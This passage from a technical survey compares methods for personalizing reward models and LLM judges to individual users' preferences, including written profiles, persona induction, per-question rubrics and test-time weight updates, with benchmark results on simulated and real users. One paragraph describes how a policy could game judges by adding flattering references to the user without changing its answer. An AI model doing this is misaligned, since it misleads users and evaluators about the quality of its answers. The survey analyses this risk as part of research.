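| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 45.2 | 28.9 | 35.2 | 30.8 |
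| GPT-4 Turbo | 49.8 | 49.3 | 39.3 | 30.9 |

Llama 3 8B Instruct shows the problem most clearly. On Preference Bench, it matched 88.3% of the labels without a context and 86.5% when the criterion was to prefer bad answers, so the criterion had almost no effect. Yet it chose correctly in 85.0% of the RPR criteria comparisons. It could use a criterion to choose between two good answers, but it judged by general quality when the criterion was to prefer a poor one. Prometheus 2 behaved similarly, although it is prompted to judge strictly by the rubric.

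The context-aware model followed the negative criterion better than any other small model, but it only partly reversed its judgements. A complete reversal would have given a score of 22.8% on Chatbot Arena, but the model scored 51.8%. Its RPR training examples were all meant to contain two good answers, so it had little training in preferring a bad one. Llama 3 70B Instruct and GPT-4 Turbo did better on Chatbot Arena without any RPR training.

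The nonsense results are harder to interpret. Llama 3 70B Instruct scored 28.9% on Preference Bench, so it usually favored the worse answer. It may have followed the request for nonsense and ignored the one for random ratings. GPT-4 Turbo's scores were close to the ideal 50%, but this could come from the random tie-breaking that lowered its results on RPR. If it gave both answers the lowest rating because neither was nonsense, tie-breaking alone would produce 50%.

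Few people want bad answers, but a user's context often conflicts with general quality in milder ways. For example, a patient may want a short answer about troponin, without details that most annotators would reward. A model that judges by general quality instead of the stated context could choose the wrong answer for that patient, even if it performs well on RPR.

### Finding the relevant part of a long profile

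A lasting user profile contains much that is irrelevant to any one question, unlike an RPR criterion, which contains only what the model needs for one comparison. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for this problem, and each of its profiles combines a person's values with their style preferences.

The values come from the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about religion, politics, family and trust. Ten of its questions place respondents on two scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from valuing economic and physical security to valuing self-expression. The researchers selected 18 people with different combinations of values from about 94,000 respondents, and turned each person's answers into a profile of about 200 statements, such as "God is not important in my life".

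The researchers then added four style preferences: long or short answers, hard or easy language, a confident or tentative tone, and warmth or coldness. These make 16 combinations, which gives 18 × 16 = 288 profiles.

The researchers matched 24 survey items with prompts from PRISM, a dataset of conversations between people and language models. One such prompt is "Should I believe in God?" For each prompt, GPT-4o wrote two answers that lean in opposite directions without mentioning the survey, then rewrote each one in contrasting styles. For a single style preference, such as length, this produces four answers: a long and a short version of each position. These form six pairs. In four of them, the answers take opposite positions, and the one that fits the user's values is labeled as preferred. In the other two, the answers share a position and differ only in style.

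The full benchmark therefore has 24 × 4 × 6 = 576 pairs of answers. Judging each pair for all 288 profiles gives 165,888 evaluations, but these all come from the same 24 questions, so the results may not hold for other topics. Three annotators checked 200 of the answers and found 98.6% acceptable, averaged over several measures.

Ghate and colleagues tested four general language models as judges (GPT-4.1-Mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B) and two trained reward models from the Skywork series. The best model's accuracy rose from 42% without a context to about 75% with a full profile. A judge that always recognized the user's position but guessed about style would get four of the six pairs right, plus half of the other two, or about 83%. The best model scored lower than this, so even it often failed to apply the user's values.

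Accuracy was above 99% when the prompt included only the relevant value and style preferences. This is largely due to how the data was filtered, because the researchers kept only conversations in which GPT-4.1, a stronger relative of GPT-4.1-Mini, chose correctly with just those preferences. The result confirms that the relevant preferences are enough to identify the intended answer, but it doesn't show that the extra statements caused the whole 25-point drop.

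Some of the extra statements may support the other answer, because real people hold mixed views and the researchers chose respondents with especially varied answers. One respondent says that God is unimportant in their life but wants children to learn religious faith. The label for "Should I believe in God?" depends only on the first statement. A judge that considers both could reasonably be less certain, and some of its errors could reflect a sensible reading of everything the respondent said.

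### Whose opinions reward models favor

Without a profile, a model can only apply its own default preferences. Ghate and colleagues found that all six models favored secular answers, giving little importance to God, national pride or respect for authority, and leaned moderately toward self-expression. Most preferred long answers, although Gemini-2.5-Flash preferred short ones. The models differed more on abortion, homosexuality and whether most people can be trusted.

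Yang (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared seven open reward models with American survey respondents. The models were older, and most of the data dates from the third quarter of 2024. Each model scored the possible answers to 493 opinion questions, and Yang converted the scores into percentages that could be compared with the answers of 60 demographic groups. The alignment for one question with N ordered choices is

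1 − W / (N − 1),

where W is the average number of steps by which the model's percentages would have to move along the scale to match the group's.

The models best matched people from the American South and people with less formal education. They also matched people with incomes below $30,000 better than they matched some religious groups and people with more extreme political views. The models ranked the groups fairly consistently (average correlation 0.67), but their rankings of education groups varied more (0.42), so the finding about education is less certain.

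This seems to conflict with the secular leaning that Ghate and colleagues found, but the two studies measured different things. Suppose a group can choose "agree", "neutral" or "disagree", and half choose "agree" and half "disagree". A model that spreads its answers evenly over the three choices has an alignment of 0.83, while one that always answers "agree" has an alignment of 0.5. A model that leans only weakly can therefore match a divided group well without matching the views of anyone in it. This might explain part of Yang's result, especially the poorer match with people who hold extreme views. Ghate and colleagues instead had models choose between two opposing answers, which shows more clearly which way they lean. The studies also used different models and questions, which may also matter.

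Yang also tried to steer the models by describing the person whose views they should represent, for example by sex, age or region. She used three formats: a short biography, an instruction to answer as a member of the group, and a survey question with its answer. Most models matched the target group better without the description. The differences were statistically significant for all three formats (p < 0.001), but the effects were small (0.064 to 0.148). With many comparisons, even a small and useless change can be statistically significant.

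Demographic descriptions are much weaker contexts than a criterion. Knowing that someone is a woman is little help in predicting her view on a particular policy, so even an excellent judge might have little reason to change its scores. Demographic labels can also encourage stereotypes. In a separate test, two of five reward models became more likely to favor stereotyped sentences after steering, while one became less likely.

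### Which explanations have evidence behind them

Unsuitable training is the best-supported cause of failure. When Pitis and colleagues changed only the training data, accuracy rose sharply on both RPR and Multifaceted Bench. Results for Llama 3 also suggest that training can matter more than size. On RPR criteria, the 8-billion-parameter version scored 67.9% before instruction training and 85.0% after it, while the 70-billion-parameter version scored only 72.6% without it. Size also helped, since the larger version scored 92.5% after instruction training.

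The adversarial criteria give direct evidence that models fall back on judging general quality. The label-swapping test by Wang and Zhao's team suggests a related problem, because the models tested had also learned to judge without properly using the preferences in their context.

Models' built-in political and religious leanings, though well documented, seem to explain little of their failure with full profiles. In tests by Ghate and colleagues, models were only 1 to 2 points more accurate for secular users than for traditional ones. If a secular bias were the main cause, the gap should have been much larger.

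Style influenced the models' choices more than values did. When one answer fit the user's values and the other fit the user's preferred style, and the instructions didn't say which should take priority, the models chose the style match roughly 66% of the time and the values match 34%, an average gap of 32.8 percentage points. The preference for style remained when the researchers cut the profile to four value statements and four style statements, so the length of the value profile doesn't explain it. But their data made style easier to detect. They told GPT-4o to make the styles as different as possible, and the long answers averaged 218 words against 49 for the short ones. Positions on values had to remain implicit, and on abortion, the answer that fit the user's values less well was sometimes neutral rather than opposed to them. The models may therefore have followed the more obvious difference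 instead of treating style as more important.

Some evidence suggests that irrelevant statements distract models. When prompted to identify the relevant parts of a value profile and write out their reasoning before choosing, GPT-4.1-Mini gained 5 to 6 points in accuracy and Qwen-2.5-7B gained 2 to 4. In one comparison about belief in God, GPT-4.1-Mini chose the answer that favored faith when it answered without written reasoning. After writing out its reasoning, it picked out the statement that God was unimportant to the user and chose the other answer. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemini-2.5-Flash did not improve, although Gemini had a tight limit on output length. To separate distraction from other difficulties, researchers could give the same model the same questions with 1, 10, 50 and 200 statements from each profile, and check separately whether the added statements support the other answer.

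## What if the user has not stated a perspective?

Most people who ask about troponin won't say whether they are cardiologists or patients. If they have compared answers before, their choices contain some information about them. Someone who keeps picking plain explanations of medical terms will probably want another one. Developers can have a language model turn these choices into a written profile, give the choices directly to the reward model, or use them to adjust its weights. All three methods are meant to reduce the inference error, the part of the earlier error bound that comes from misjudging who is asking.

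### How many choices a profile needs

Pitis and colleagues tested written profiles on their five synthetic users. GPT-4 Turbo had invented these users from randomly labelled comparisons. It also played each user, choosing between the answers in three sets of 32 comparisons from the RPR training data.

In a separate step, GPT-4 Turbo received 2 to 32 of these choices, but not the profile behind them, and wrote a new profile. It had to group choices that seemed to reflect the same values, draft the profile, check it against every choice and revise it, without assuming that the user had typical tastes. The context-aware reward model then judged the RPR test set with the new profile as its context. The table gives the percentage of labels it matched, with all labels supplied by GPT-4 Turbo.

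| Synthetic user | No profile | From 2 choices | From 8 | From 32 | True profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes scientific detail and ethical questions | 64.9 | 68.4 | 66.7 | 78.8 | 80.8 |
| Likes direct, factual answers | 78.0 | 86.4 | 86.3 | 89.2 | 91.8 |
| Likes stories and metaphors | 31.3 | 55.5 | 66.9 | 76.4 | 81.5 |
| Likes poetic language and cultural references | 37.0 | 51.2 | 67.8 | 75.9 | 80.1 |
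| Likes practicality, privacy, humor and more | 53.0 | 57.1 | 60.1 | 60.5 | 67.2 |
| Average | 52.8 | 63.7 | 69.6 | 76.2 | 80.3 |

On average, two choices gave about 40% of the improvement that the true profile gave, and 32 choices gave about 85%. Roughly 70% of the early gain came from the two users who like stories and poetic language, because their tastes are contrary to the model's defaults. For a user with ordinary tastes, a couple of choices add much less.

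The experiment also shows that the profiles GPT-4 Turbo wrote depended on which answers the users chose. Without a profile, the reward model matched 78.0% of the labels for the user who likes facts and 31.3% for the one who likes stories, so these two users must disagree on at least 46.7% of the test comparisons. All five users had judged the same sets of 32 comparisons, so if GPT-4 Turbo had not used their choices, it would have written much the same profile for both of these users. The reward model's error rates for the two would then have added up to at least 46.7%, but they added up to only 34.4%.

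Results with real users would probably be worse. GPT-4 Turbo invented the users, made their choices, inferred the new profiles and labelled the test set, so the experiment measures how well the model could recover its own descriptions. The answers in each RPR pair also differ in ways that are easy to name. Real people are less consistent, as the three-day repetition test showed, and few would judge 32 pairs of answers before asking a question.

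### Testing explanations on the user's other choices

A real choice can have several explanations. A patient who picks the plain troponin answer may like its vocabulary, its length or its advice to get medical help. Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, deal with this by checking possible explanations against choices that they hold back. Their method has three steps:

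1. A language model receives a prompt and two answers, but nothing about the user. It suggests which answer the user might prefer and why. SynthesizeMe keeps the explanation only if the prediction matches the user's choice. It repeats this ten times with different subsets of the user's choices and keeps the set of explanations that best predicts the held-back choices.
2. The language model writes a short persona from these explanations.
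3. The language model predicts the user's choices again, this time with the persona. After another ten attempts, SynthesizeMe keeps the past choices, with their explanations, that are most useful for predicting the held-back ones.

The judge then receives the persona and the selected examples as text. The held-back choices guard against overfitting, but there are often so few of them that an explanation can pass the test by luck. If a user has three, a judge that decides by coin toss has a 1 in 8 chance of getting them all right, and at least one of ten independent attempts would do so about 74% of the time.

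Ryan and colleagues tested the method on the choices of 131 real people from Chatbot Arena and 723 from PRISM, with half of them reserved for testing. They kept only users with at least five comparisons, prompts that GPT-4o-mini classified as open to personal taste, and pairs on which five LLM judges strongly disagreed. This filtering makes the benchmark much harder than ordinary Chatbot Arena data, where judges matched more than 70% of choices without context. The results below are for Llama 3.3 70B.

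| Method | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| LLM judge, no user information | 56.7 | 54.4 |
| LLM judge with demographic details | not available | 53.9 |
| LLM judge with persona only | 53.7 | 53.8 |
| LLM judge with selected examples only | 62.0 | 57.8 |
| LLM judge with persona and examples | 62.0 | 57.0 |
| Trained reward model, no user information | 71.5 | 63.5 |
| Trained reward model with persona | 72.2 | 64.0 |

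The persona alone didn't help the judge, so its whole improvement came from the examples. Personas were more useful for the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Its accuracy on Chatbot Arena rose from 53.7% to 59.2% with a persona written using instructions that the 70B model helped develop. Adding the examples raised it to 61.6%. The margins of error for these judges are about 4 points on Chatbot Arena and just over 1 point on PRISM, so the smaller differences mean little.

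The trained reward model had no information about the user and still beat every personalized judge. It had learned from thousands of choices on the same platforms, and adding a persona improved it by less than the margin of error. One possible reason is that people may largely agree on some of the benchmark's pairs, which were selected because LLM judges disagree on them. A model that has learned what Chatbot Arena visitors usually like can predict such choices without information about the individual visitor.

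The judge became more accurate with more history. On Chatbot Arena, its accuracy rose by about 0.8 points for each additional choice between 2 and 15, and five choices were enough for it to beat the judge that had no user information. SynthesizeMe also improved results in 12 of 14 tests with Qwen, GPT and Gemini models. The exceptions were Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro on Chatbot Arena. Ryan and colleagues suggest that Google may have trained these models on the same public data.

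### A new rubric for each question

SynthesizeMe writes one persona per user, whereas P-GenRM, by Zhang and colleagues, writes a new user description and weighted rubric for each question. For one PRISM user who asked for music recommendations, the rubric gave 30 of 100 points to helpful, specific suggestions and 20 to accuracy. When the same user asked whether people are responsible for immoral actions, the rubric added 15 points for philosophical engagement and openness.

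P-GenRM uses three of the user's past choices. Zhang and colleagues first trained it to imitate assessments that led to correct verdicts, using OpenAI's reasoning model o3 to write them. They then used reinforcement learning with the reward

R = 0.5 × P + 1.0 × O.

O is 1 if the answer the user chose gets the higher score and 0 otherwise. P is another model's rating, from 0 to 1, of how well the assessment covers the preferences that the user stated or that a language model inferred. In the last stage, the training data contained more and more difficult comparisons, and the reward depended only on the verdict.

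At test time, P-GenRM can also draw on similar users, whom it finds by sorting people into 50 groups according to their inferred preferences. An answer's final score is

s = (average over the user's own rubrics) + (average over similar users' rubrics).

The table shows what each step contributed for the 8-billion-parameter version.

| Version | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted as a judge | 56.4 | 52.0 |
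| After imitation | 66.8 | 57.1 |
| After reinforcement learning | 71.1 | 63.8 |
| After training on difficult comparisons (P-GenRM) | 72.7 | 65.3 |
| P-GenRM with 32 rubrics for the user | 75.6 | 67.7 |
| P-GenRM with 16 rubrics for the user and 8 similar users | 75.9 | 68.1 |
| P-GenRM with 8 similar users only | 66.9 | 57.7 |
| Ordinary trained reward model, for comparison | 67.2 | 63.3 |

Unlike SynthesizeMe, P-GenRM clearly beat the ordinary reward model on both datasets. Before the final stage, leaving out either part of the reward lowered accuracy on Chatbot Arena. It fell from 71.1% to 70.2% without P and to 69.1% without O.

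Adding similar users helped little more than adding rubrics for the same user. Replacing 16 of the 32 rubrics with 8 similar users raised accuracy by 0.3 to 0.4 points, which is within the margin of error, though it required fewer assessments. Using 16 similar users instead of 8 lowered accuracy to 72.6% and 64.6%, probably because the additional users were less similar, since the formula gives the group the same total weight in both cases.

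With this formula, similar users' rubrics can also outweigh the user's own. Suppose a patient's own rubrics give the clinical troponin answer 5.0 points and the plain one 7.0. If the similar users are mostly clinicians, their rubrics might give the clinical answer 7.5 and the plain one 5.0. The clinical answer then wins by 12.5 to 12.0.

P-GenRM also needs enough history from each user. Versions trained with one, two, three and four past choices per user scored 59.8%, 64.6%, 72.7% and 72.5% on Chatbot Arena. With one or two choices, it did worse than the ordinary reward model, so a chatbot would do better to start with general preferences and personalize later.

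Zhang and colleagues tested whether rubrics for each question are better than a fixed persona by trying each with o3, without further training. On Chatbot Arena, o3 scored 64.5% by itself, 67.7% with SynthesizeMe's persona and 69.1% with P-GenRM's instructions. On PRISM, the scores were 56.3%, 58.5% and 63.9%. The PRISM comparison may overstate the benefit of adapting to each question, because P-GenRM's instructions include fields for preferences that users stated, namely the answer style they asked for and their ratings of what mattered in earlier choices.

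### Training the summary and the reward model together

A language model that summarizes a user's history may leave out the kind of answer the user likes. *Learning to summarize user information for personalized reinforcement learning from human feedback* (Nam, Wan and colleagues, 2025) found that models not trained for this task, even GPT-4, often write summaries that focus on past topics instead. For example, "has asked about blood tests" could describe both the cardiologist and the patient, even though they may want different kinds of answers.

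Their method, PLUS, rewards a summary z according to how well it helps the reward model predict one of the user's choices:

reward = log σ(r(x, z, y_w) − r(x, z, y_l)),

where y_w is the answer the user chose and y_l is the other one. If the summary about blood tests leaves the two troponin answers with equal scores, its reward is −0.69. If "Prefers explanations without medical terms" puts the chosen answer 2 points ahead, its reward is −0.13. Reinforcement learning then makes summaries of the better kind more likely.

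Training alternates between the summarizer, which learns from the rewards its summaries receive, and the reward model, which then learns to use those summaries better. *RLPF* (2024) had already rewarded summaries for helping a language model predict a user's next activity, but it kept that model fixed.

Nam and colleagues report that PLUS improved on the accuracy of an ordinary Bradley-Terry model by 11% to 77%. The upper figure must be a relative improvement, since a model that starts near 50% can't gain 77 percentage points. With new users and topics, PLUS did 25% better than the best earlier personalized reward model. One test set is very simple, because half its users prefer to talk about dogs and half about cats, but the researchers also used PRISM.

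The gains may depend on the setting. In *Using Context Is Not Enough*, Wang and colleagues found that PLUS was only 0.2 to 1.9 points more accurate than an ordinary reward model. They tested it with simulated users, four past choices per user and reward models with 0.5 or 1 billion parameters. Model size alone doesn't explain the difference, since Nam and colleagues also trained reward models with 0.5 billion parameters, paired with a 3-billion-parameter summarizer.

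### Does the model use the direction of past choices?

Developers can also skip the profile and put a user's past comparisons directly into the reward model's input. In *FSPO*, Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2026) treat this as learning how to learn. They train a model on many users so that it can infer a new user's preferences from a few labelled choices. This works only if the model uses the labels as well as the text of the answers.

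Wang and colleagues tested whether a model's predictions follow the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in a user's history by swapping some of those labels. They kept a modified history only if every simulated user whose tastes fit it would prefer the other answer. On average, only 14.05% of correct predictions changed after the swap. This flip rate would be 0% for a model that ignored the labels and 100% for one that followed them perfectly.

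Telling the model to pay attention to the labels didn't solve the problem. Wang and colleagues added such an instruction during both training and testing. With two simulated users, one who values helpfulness and one who values honesty, the flip rate rose only from 6.8% to 9.0%. With four users, it fell from 20.8% to 8.2%.

Their test-time training method instead uses the choices to set temporary weights that adjust the scores of new answers. They proved that, in a simplified one-layer model, reversing every label exactly reverses this adjustment. Suppose the model by default scores the clinical troponin answer 1 point above the plain one. A clinician's history adds 2 points to that gap, so the clinical answer leads by 3. If every label is reversed, the history subtracts 2 points instead, and the plain answer leads by 1.

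The method's average flip rate was 77.81%. The rate can fall short of 100% because the default preference remains. If the clinician's history adds only half a point, the clinical answer leads by 1.5 points before the reversal and still leads by 0.5 points after it.

The table shows accuracy on new comparisons for the 0.5-billion-parameter model. The third dataset, PersonalLLM, simulates 120 users by combining the scores of ten reward models in different proportions.

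| Method | Two simulated users | Four simulated users | PersonalLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| No user information | 49.9 | 58.4 | 48.8 |
| Written summary (PLUS) | 51.8 | 58.9 | 50.7 |
| Past choices in the input | 53.3 | 60.5 | 51.1 |
| Test-time training | 75.4 | 64.0 | 61.3 |

With two users, the model given past choices in its input reached 97.06% accuracy on its training data but only 53.3% on new questions from the same users. It had apparently memorized features of the training examples instead of learning to interpret past choices. Test-time training generalized much better, and its advantage came from the rule for updating the weights. When Wang and colleagues replaced that rule with one meant for predicting the next word, accuracy for the two users fell from 75.4% to 50.1%.

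All of this evidence comes from simulated users with perfectly consistent tastes. The first task also requires very little personalization, since the history only has to show which of two known users is asking. Wang and colleagues didn't test a larger model, which may read labels more reliably, as GPT-4 Turbo did when it wrote the RPR profiles.

### Accuracy, cost and control

No experiment compares good versions of all the methods on the same real users. In Wang and colleagues' tests, updating the weights was the most accurate method. On real choices, P-GenRM had the best results, but it combines written profiles with extensive training. SynthesizeMe's 70B judge did better with selected examples than with a persona, which suggests that a short description can lose useful details. The learned user vectors that Ryan and colleagues tested scored below their ordinary reward model.

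| | Written profile | Past choices in the input | Weight update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work for a new user | Write and perhaps test a profile | None | Process the past choices once |
| Work for each judgement | Read a short text; P-GenRM also writes an assessment | Read the whole history again | Score the answers with the adjusted weights |
| What the user can read | The profile | The choices, but not what the model concludes from them | Only the original choices |
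| How the user can correct it | Edit a sentence | Delete or change a choice | Delete or change a choice and repeat the update |

Test-time training was 1.7 to 1.8 times as fast as putting past choices in the input, and 6 to 10 times as fast as finetuning the model for each user. P-GenRM is slower than a model that only returns a score, because it writes out its reasoning. On eight A100 processors, it judged the Chatbot Arena test set in about 14 minutes, or 23 minutes with 16 rubrics and 8 similar users. A 70-billion-parameter reward model with SynthesizeMe's prompts took 90 minutes and was less accurate (72.1%, compared with 75.9% for P-GenRM).

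A written profile gives users the most direct control, but editing it won't always have the expected effect. If the judge relies mainly on the examples next to the persona, as SynthesizeMe's 70B judge seems to, it may keep scoring clinical answers higher after the user deletes "prefers medical detail". A PLUS summary can also mislead the person who reads it, even if it helps the reward model, because PLUS rewards summaries only for predicting choices.

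### Wrong and stereotyped profiles

GPT-4 Turbo wrote convincing profiles from random choices, so a plausible profile may still be wrong. Ryan and colleagues looked for better evidence in PRISM, whose users wrote a sentence or two about what they most wanted from a language model. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each persona strongly matched a user's statement. Of the personas written by the 70B model, 56.1% matched their own user's statement, and 46% to 47% matched a randomly chosen user's. The personas contain some information about individuals, along with much that would fit almost anyone. Among the Chatbot Arena personas, 93 belonged to a group that values analytical depth and 8 to a group that values humor.

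A generic profile mostly wastes space, but a stereotyped one can do harm. If 70% of people who ask about blood tests in everyday language were patients, a profile that called all of them patients would be right 70% of the time and wrong about every clinician in the group. Average accuracy would rise even though the system had learned nothing about any individual.

Similar users can be a poor guide to an individual's preferences. P-GenRM's scores based only on similar users matched 57.7% of PRISM choices, fewer than an ordinary reward model matched. Demographic details didn't improve SynthesizeMe's 70B judge, but examples of the user's own choices did. Relying on past choices instead of personal characteristics should reduce stereotyping, although a language model can still infer someone's age or occupation from their questions and apply stereotypes.

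Zhang and colleagues also checked whether P-GenRM is less accurate for small groups. Its accuracy on PRISM was 65.2% averaged over the 50 groups and 65.3% averaged over all comparisons, so members of large groups had no overall advantage. Accuracy in individual groups ranged from 58.1% to 75.1%. The test can't rule out stereotyping, because the groups are based on the inferred preferences. If the system mistakes a clinician for a patient, it may place the clinician in the patients' group, where the average hides the error.

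Even an accurate profile can't show that a user's situation has changed. For example, a cardiologist who has chosen technical answers for years may ask about troponin in order to explain a result to a relative. P-GenRM writes a new rubric for each question, but neither the question nor the user's history would contain any sign of the change.

Information stated by the user can improve predictions based on an inferred profile. In a preliminary test by Zhang and colleagues on 15% of the PRISM data, o3 matched 62.4% of users' choices without user information and 64.0% after inferring a persona. Using the user's own description of how the AI should answer gave almost the same result (64.2%). Combining the persona, that description and the user's ratings of what matters in an answer raised accuracy to 66.2%. The differences are small, but they suggest that a chatbot with a long history of a user's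 choices can still benefit from asking what the user wants.

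## Do the gains hold for real people and for the models trained on the scores?

In most experiments so far, a language model invented the users, so the gains may not hold for real people. Even a reward model that predicts real people's choices well can train a poor policy, because training reinforces whatever scores highly, including answers the reward model overrates.

### How well simulated people match real ones

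In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared people with simulations of themselves. They invited back 530 people from 52 countries who had contributed to the PRISM dataset two years earlier. In each of four rounds, participants talked to four language models side by side, without knowing which was which, and ranked them.

GPT-4o then played the role of each participant, using the person's demographic details, values and description of how an AI should behave. In one version, it read the participant's real conversations and ranked the four models. In the other, it held its own conversations and then ranked the models.

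Kendall's τ measures how well two rankings agree. Four models form six pairs, and if C pairs are in the same order in both rankings and D pairs are in the opposite order, then

τ = (C − D) / 6.

Identical rankings give 1, and unrelated rankings average 0.

| Source of the ranking | Average τ with the person's ranking | Picked the person's favorite |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0 | 25% |
| GPT-4o, after its own conversations | 0.11 | 32.3% |
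| GPT-4o, after reading the person's conversations | 0.22 | 40.1% |
| The person's own ratings | 0.57 | 68.8% |

The last row is a realistic ceiling because participants' own 0-to-100 ratings of each conversation didn't always match their rankings. A τ of 0.22 corresponds to ordering about 61% of pairs correctly, compared with just under 80% for the person's own ratings.

Yet the simulations reproduced the four models' overall popularity almost perfectly (correlations of 0.98 and 0.99). Errors about individuals largely cancel out in an average. A judge that assumed everyone had the average person's taste would also match a population's overall preferences, so such a match is poor evidence that synthetic profiles capture individuals.

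GPT-4o's choices also depended on the order of the models. After its own conversations, it ranked the first model best in 44.9% of cases and the last model best in 7.2%. People ranked the model in each position best in between 23% and 29% of cases. Randomizing the order keeps any one model from benefiting overall, but the individual labels are still noisy.

Adding examples of a person's earlier judgements to a judge's input helps it simulate that person slightly better. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), the examples raised the judge's score on this task by 2.8 points for harmlessness and 1.4 points for helpfulness, averaged over 64 combinations of model, type of example and number of examples.

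The simulated users also wrote differently from real people. A language model rated both groups' messages on scales from 1 to 10. Simulated users averaged 3.6 for repeating details from their profile, compared with 1.4 for real people, and 2.3 for naturalness, compared with 7.3. A simulated patient might begin, "As a retired teacher who values plain language", while a real one might type "troponin high??". A reward model trained on such users may therefore rely on a clearer statement of perspective than people usually give. However, Kirk and colleagues simulated the users with GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and a simple prompt. They note that newer simulators, trained specifically to behave like people, may do better.

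### What goes wrong with real conversations

Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, looked for where personalization fails. They divided it into three steps: extracting facts about a user from old conversations, choosing the facts that matter for a new prompt, and using them in the answer. Three paid annotators judged the results of each step.

The annotators found problems with an additional 22% of the extracted facts when the facts came from real chat logs instead of synthetic ones. More than half of the doubtful facts were overgeneralizations, such as "is learning French" after a single translation request. In 16% of cases, the model confused the task with the user. For example, it recorded that someone had five years of marketing experience because they had asked for a fictional cover letter. Many of these errors seem fixable. In a small test with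 250 facts, a classifier trained on the annotators' judgements sent doubtful facts back for revision, and the share that people accepted rose from 58% to over 90%.

Language models also marked too many facts as relevant. The annotators thought that about 20% of a user's facts should affect the answer to a given prompt, while the models selected 40% to 60%. One small model marked a user's creativity as relevant to a question about the difference between a mode and a scale in music. Agreement was higher among the five models tested (average kappa of 0.60) than among the annotators (0.43) or between the models and the annotators (0.30). Checking a synthetic dataset by having several language models vote, as RewardAnything's developers did, could therefore miss errors that the models share.

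In the last step, the models wrote personalized answers using only facts that the annotators had judged relevant. The annotators still rated 54.6% of these answers as no better than a generic one. On a scale where 3 is neutral, the annotators' average rating was 3.18, while the averages for LLM judges ranged from 3.41 to 4.02.

Part of the inflation comes from judges that reward answers for mentioning the user in phrases like "Given your interest in machine learning". The annotators showed almost no preference for such phrases. A policy trained on these judges' scores could learn to begin its troponin answer with "As a cardiologist, you'll know" and then give the same explanation it would give anyone else.

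Zhang and colleagues also trained reward models on the annotators' ratings, but the models' scores correlated only weakly with those ratings (about 0.3). The models were small, with at most 1.5 billion parameters, and the ratings covered only 367 combinations of an answer pair and a user fact. Different annotators' ratings also correlated weakly with one another (0.325). The annotators were judging on behalf of strangers, and a remark that seems presumptuous to an annotator might please the user.

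Users can notice problems that outside annotators and LLM judges would miss. *Language Models Don’t Know What You Want* describes a research tool that infers a user's interests and writes reports to suit them. The tool beat competing systems in tests with synthetic users and LLM judges, but interviews with real users revealed nine kinds of error that those judges couldn't detect.

### A benchmark built from real questions

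*Personalized RewardBench* contains 2,830 real questions, each from a different user, about arts and entertainment, lifestyle, or society and culture. Each question comes with about five criteria based on what the user said they needed. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, wrote one answer to meet the criteria and another to avoid them. The users never chose between the answers, so the labels are correct only if each user would prefer the one that meets the criteria.

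Five annotators rated the answers from 1 to 5, and the researchers had the problematic answers rewritten. The table shows the range of average final ratings across the three subject areas.

| Quality | Answers that meet the criteria | Answers that avoid them |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 4.94–4.99 | 4.55–4.72 |
| Relevance | 4.97–4.99 | 4.50–4.63 |
| Helpfulness | 4.89–4.97 | 4.30–4.55 |
| Meeting the user's criteria | 4.84–4.93 | 1.44–1.49 |

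The rejected answers scored lower on every general quality, by 0.27 to 0.67 points, compared with a gap of about 3.4 points on the personal criteria. The researchers conclude that the answers are equivalent in general quality and differ only on the personal criteria, but the smaller gap can still help a reward model that knows nothing about the user identify the preferred answer.

In the main tests, the reward models did not receive the users' profiles. The table gives the percentage of pairs that each judged correctly.

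| Judge | Arts | Lifestyle | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.4 | 75.9 | 75.5 |
| InternLM2 7B, a scalar reward model | 66.0 | 71.7 | 75.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67.3 | 70.7 | 73.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 65.5 | 70.9 | 66.8 |
| RM-R1 14B | 64.8 | 69.0 | 69.7 |
| Simple classifier that uses only function words | 65.0 | 64.5 | 61.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash with the user's criteria | 97.8 | 99.1 | 98.6 |

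The best result without user information, 75.9%, therefore measures how often the answer that met the user's criteria also seemed better in general, not how well Gemini applies a person's preferences. The researchers acknowledge that some criteria would suit almost anyone. Even a perfect judge might not score much higher without information about the user.

The last row shows that the criteria nearly always identify the intended answer. But Gemini was judging answers it had written with those same criteria in its instructions, which partly explains the high score. Like the human check of the RPR labels, this result shows that the labels are clear, but it doesn't show that the users would agree with them.

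Writing style also predicts some of the labels. The simple classifier used only the frequencies of words such as "the" and "of", yet it was right 61% to 65% of the time. It had the advantage of training on other pairs from the same benchmark. The reward models seem to depend less on wording, since paraphrasing every answer changed the accuracy of six of them by at most 2.1 percentage points.

### Adding the user's history

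The benchmark also includes a profile of each user, with ten of their earlier questions and the explanations they posted with them. Adding this profile to the reward models' input lowered their accuracy. The researchers attribute the drop to training, because ordinary reward models learn from prompts and answers without a user history.

They then trained a language model, called a planner, to turn the history into criteria. They trained it on about 24,000 other questions, each with a profile and the user's actual criteria. For a new question, the planner predicted the criteria, and the reward model used them in place of the profile. This restored the lost accuracy and often raised it above what the reward model achieved without a profile.

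The improvement fits the earlier finding that models apply a short criterion more easily than a long profile. But the history may not have helped. The planner also received the question, and it could have learned what people usually want from questions of that kind. For example, "Explains whether the result is an emergency" is a sensible criterion for the troponin question no matter who asks it. Researchers could measure the value of the history by comparing this planner with one that receives only the question.

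Specialized training gave mixed results. The researchers trained five types of reward model on Chatbot Arena choices, with and without a summary of each user's history, and tested them on the benchmark. Adding the summary improved 12 of 15 results for 8-billion-parameter models but only 5 of 15 for 3-billion-parameter models. A 3-billion-parameter Bradley-Terry model without the summary had the highest accuracy in each of the three subject areas. According to the method description, even the version without the summary received some profile information, so the comparison measures the effect of adding the summary, not of personalization as a whole.

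### Does a more accurate reward model produce better answers?

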